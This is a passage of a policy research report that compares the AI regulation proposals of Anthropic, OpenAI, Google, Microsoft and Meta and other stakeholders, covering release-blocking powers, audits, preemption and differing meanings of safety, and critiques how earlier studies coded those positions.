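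The table below splits their headings into narrower items. The entries for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come mainly from the companies' own 2026 documents: Anthropic's June framework (2026), OpenAI's policy agenda (2026) and later posts by Lehane, and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). The entries for Microsoft and Meta rely on Pielemeier and colleagues.

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft (2023) | Meta |
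|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government can stop a release | For, with several possible designs | Against | Not proposed; developers attest that they followed their own rules | For, through licences | Against any review before release |
| Outside audits | Required, with published reviews | Required | Yearly, with confidential reports | Testing as part of licensing | Not mentioned |
| Regular disclosure | Risk reports every six months | Risk assessments and results | Safety frameworks | Yearly transparency reports | Hardly addressed |
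| Preemption | Only by a federal law as strong as its own proposal | For, once a comprehensive federal law exists | Federal lead on national security; no explicit position | Position unclear | No position recorded |
| Slowing development | For a short pause between models | For shared standards on when to slow or stop | Not proposed in June | Advance notice of large training runs | Against delays of even a month |

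Pielemeier and colleagues summarise Anthropic as wanting an agency with explicit power to block model releases. The June framework is more tentative. It gives policymakers a range of options, such as letting the agency act only by going to court, and suggests that they could begin with a lighter version. Pielemeier and colleagues also use Anthropic's own essays, which may be firmer. By October the company was circulating a draft federal bill with a specific threshold. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quotes a Politico report that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. All of these documents are correctly coded as "for" a power to block releases, but a company could easily accept the October version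 and reject a broader power.

Pielemeier and colleagues also report that OpenAI did not address whether the federal testing agency should be able to halt a release. OpenAI did address this in its June blueprint, which it published on the same day as the agenda they used and which would not let the testers block a release. OpenAI's short announcement of the blueprint, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), mentions only that the agency should be stronger, so a researcher who coded the announcement alone would also have found no position.

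Anthropic and Google both propose outside checks, but their proposals are very different. Anthropic's evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models, and publish a review saying whether it disagrees with the company's view of the risk. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, a government agency could assign highly rated ones at random.

Under Google's proposal, auditors would at first check only whether a company had followed its own published framework. They would work from a predefined set of documents, let the company respond to findings before finishing the report, and then send it confidentially to a new industry-funded body under federal oversight, which Google calls FARO. Audits against shared safety standards might come later. The paper says that companies "could" hire auditors in the meantime, and Google's announcement of it, *Read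 our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), calls the audits "voluntary". So a single item for "supports outside audits" would combine at least three questions: whether the law requires the audit, whether the auditor judges the risk itself, and who gets to read the result.

The two companies' proposals would also cover different developers. Anthropic's rules would apply above 10²⁵ training operations, but only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Google suggests a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until someone develops a test of capabilities. A large company whose biggest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would fall under Anthropic's proposal but not Google's.

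Pielemeier and colleagues describe OpenAI's "reverse federalism" but omit the most direct sentence on preemption in the agenda they list, in which OpenAI supports preempting state laws on the same frontier safety risks once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Their entry for Microsoft cites its president Brad Smith's criticism of the current patchwork of rules. Like Anthropic's "patchwork" remark in 2025, this criticism does not establish a position on preemption.

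**Slowing development.** The comparison describes OpenAI as more cautious on pacing than Anthropic, but it omits OpenAI's September post. In that post, Lehane asks for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and says OpenAI will advocate for them internationally "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". The row may need another update because the leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among those who called for limits on frontier AI in December.

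A bigger problem is that Microsoft's document dates from 2023. OpenAI also asked for licensing that year and now opposes government approval. If the comparison had used OpenAI's 2023 testimony, the two companies would appear to agree. Microsoft may still want licences, but a 2023 document can't show that it does, so leaving its 2026 cell blank would be safer.

Meta's entries come from an essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as writing that any policy that slows American releases, "even by a month", could put American leadership at risk.

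### General support and disagreement over details

A pattern is better supported when it appears in more separate sets of statements. Six analyses of the AI Action Plan comments (the Harvard study, the two IAPP articles, and comparisons in Just Security, Fortune (2025) and Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*) count as one measurement because they rely on the same consultation.

By that rule, the 2020 consultation, the 2025 comments and the companies' 2026 proposals count as three independent measurements. All three support the claim that most stakeholders favour some regulation but disagree about what it should contain. The Senate hearings also fit this claim, although Leach did not set out to measure support.

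The pattern held from 2020 to 2026, but was weaker in 2025. Transformer described OpenAI's submission that year as pushing back against all regulation. By July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) found that they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this the first time the three had converged in writing.

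Agreement of this kind is easy to reach before the difficult details are written. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a close reading of OpenAI's blueprint, concluded that the company had specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds or assessing institutions. Policymakers would have to define most of these. Another company could support the same blueprint and later oppose every proposed threshold.

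### Business, NGOs and the range within industry

The 2020 consultation is the only strong measurement showing that businesses favour laxer regulation on average than NGOs do. Two weaker measurements from 2025 point the same way. The Harvard study found that industry favoured light regulation more than civil society did, although its civil society category includes business associations. On California's register for SB 53, at least three of the four organisations that opposed the bill unless amended were trade associations. Nobody seems to have asked both groups the same closed questions since ChatGPT's release, so we cannot tell whether the gap has grown or shrunk.

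The average is also a poor guide to any one organisation's position. In the 2025 comments, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned the government against a "risk-only" mindset, while Anthropic, an AI company, wanted to keep the federal AI Safety Institute and give it a firmer legal basis. These positions are the reverse of what the two organisations' types would suggest.

Differences within industry have better support. They appear in the 2025 comments, in the two records of companies' positions on particular bills, and in the 2026 proposals. The comments and the bill records are not fully independent, because companies often repeat themselves in comments and letters. Fortune (2025) concluded from the submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google that the companies did not all want the same things. The evidence from 2020 is only a hint that technology companies varied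 more in their concern than other businesses.

Nearly all of this evidence is about the same five or six companies. Positions may be spread quite differently among the hundreds of smaller firms that build or use AI. Some gaps between the large companies may be closing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September 2026 that the three had been talking about creating one together. Anthropic and Meta are still about as far apart on delaying releases as the item allows.

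### Preemption since 2025

The 2020 consultation could not measure positions on American preemption, and Leach does not treat preemption as a theme of the 2023 and 2024 hearings. The evidence that it divides stakeholders therefore begins in 2025, with measurements of the AI Action Plan comments and of the companies' statements on bills and federal law.

Even in 2025 the division was less clear than summaries suggested. Just Security lists preemption of state AI laws among the themes on which submissions converged, but names only Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, as explicitly supporting it. Many organisations also asked for a national privacy law that would override state privacy laws, according to IAPP. A coder who counted those separate requests as support for preempting state AI laws would greatly overstate that support.

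By 2026, hardly any leading developers were simply for or against federal preemption of state AI laws. Google explicitly supported preempting state laws on frontier models in its 2025 submission. In its 2026 paper, it says it has supported initiatives in various states and wants the federal government to lead on national security. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept preemption under conditions, but their conditions differ. OpenAI asks for a "comprehensive" federal framework without saying how strict it must be. Anthropic asks for one that matches the strongest measures in its own proposal. It would limit preemption to the specific functions that Congress takes over, and it says complying with federal rules should not shield a company from liability under state law.

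A federal law that required yearly procedural audits and incident reports but included no power to stop a release might well satisfy OpenAI's condition for supporting preemption, but it would fail Anthropic's. A dataset that recorded both positions only as "conditional support" would show the two companies as agreeing.

### What speakers mean by safety

In every source that covers more than one type of speaker, from the 2020 consultation to the 2026 proposals, "safety" is used with different meanings. No study has measured these differences reliably. The Harvard study came closest by counting worldviews, but its rules put opposite requests under the same label.

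Endangering safety was one of six concerns in the 2020 questionnaire, alongside discrimination and inaccurate results. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy wanted a law aimed at large models that could threaten national security. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, asked the government to address both current harms, such as privacy violations and discrimination, and catastrophic risks, IAPP reported.

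The companies differ even when they all discuss frontier models. Anthropic's framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Google proposes benchmarks for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and would leave everyday applications such as chatbots largely to existing law, with some amendments. A critique in Tech Policy Press argues that this division helps determine which harms count as AI problems. Zuckerberg thinks the main danger is that one company or government might monopolise powerful AI. Platformer described this as redefining AI safety from a question of whether people can control the systems to one of who holds power.

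A single scale of strictness would misplace some stakeholders, such as CDT. In its 2025 comments, CDT opposed restrictions on open models but asked for stronger safeguards on the government's own use of AI. It would look lax on a scale built from items about frontier models and strict on one built from items about discrimination and oversight.
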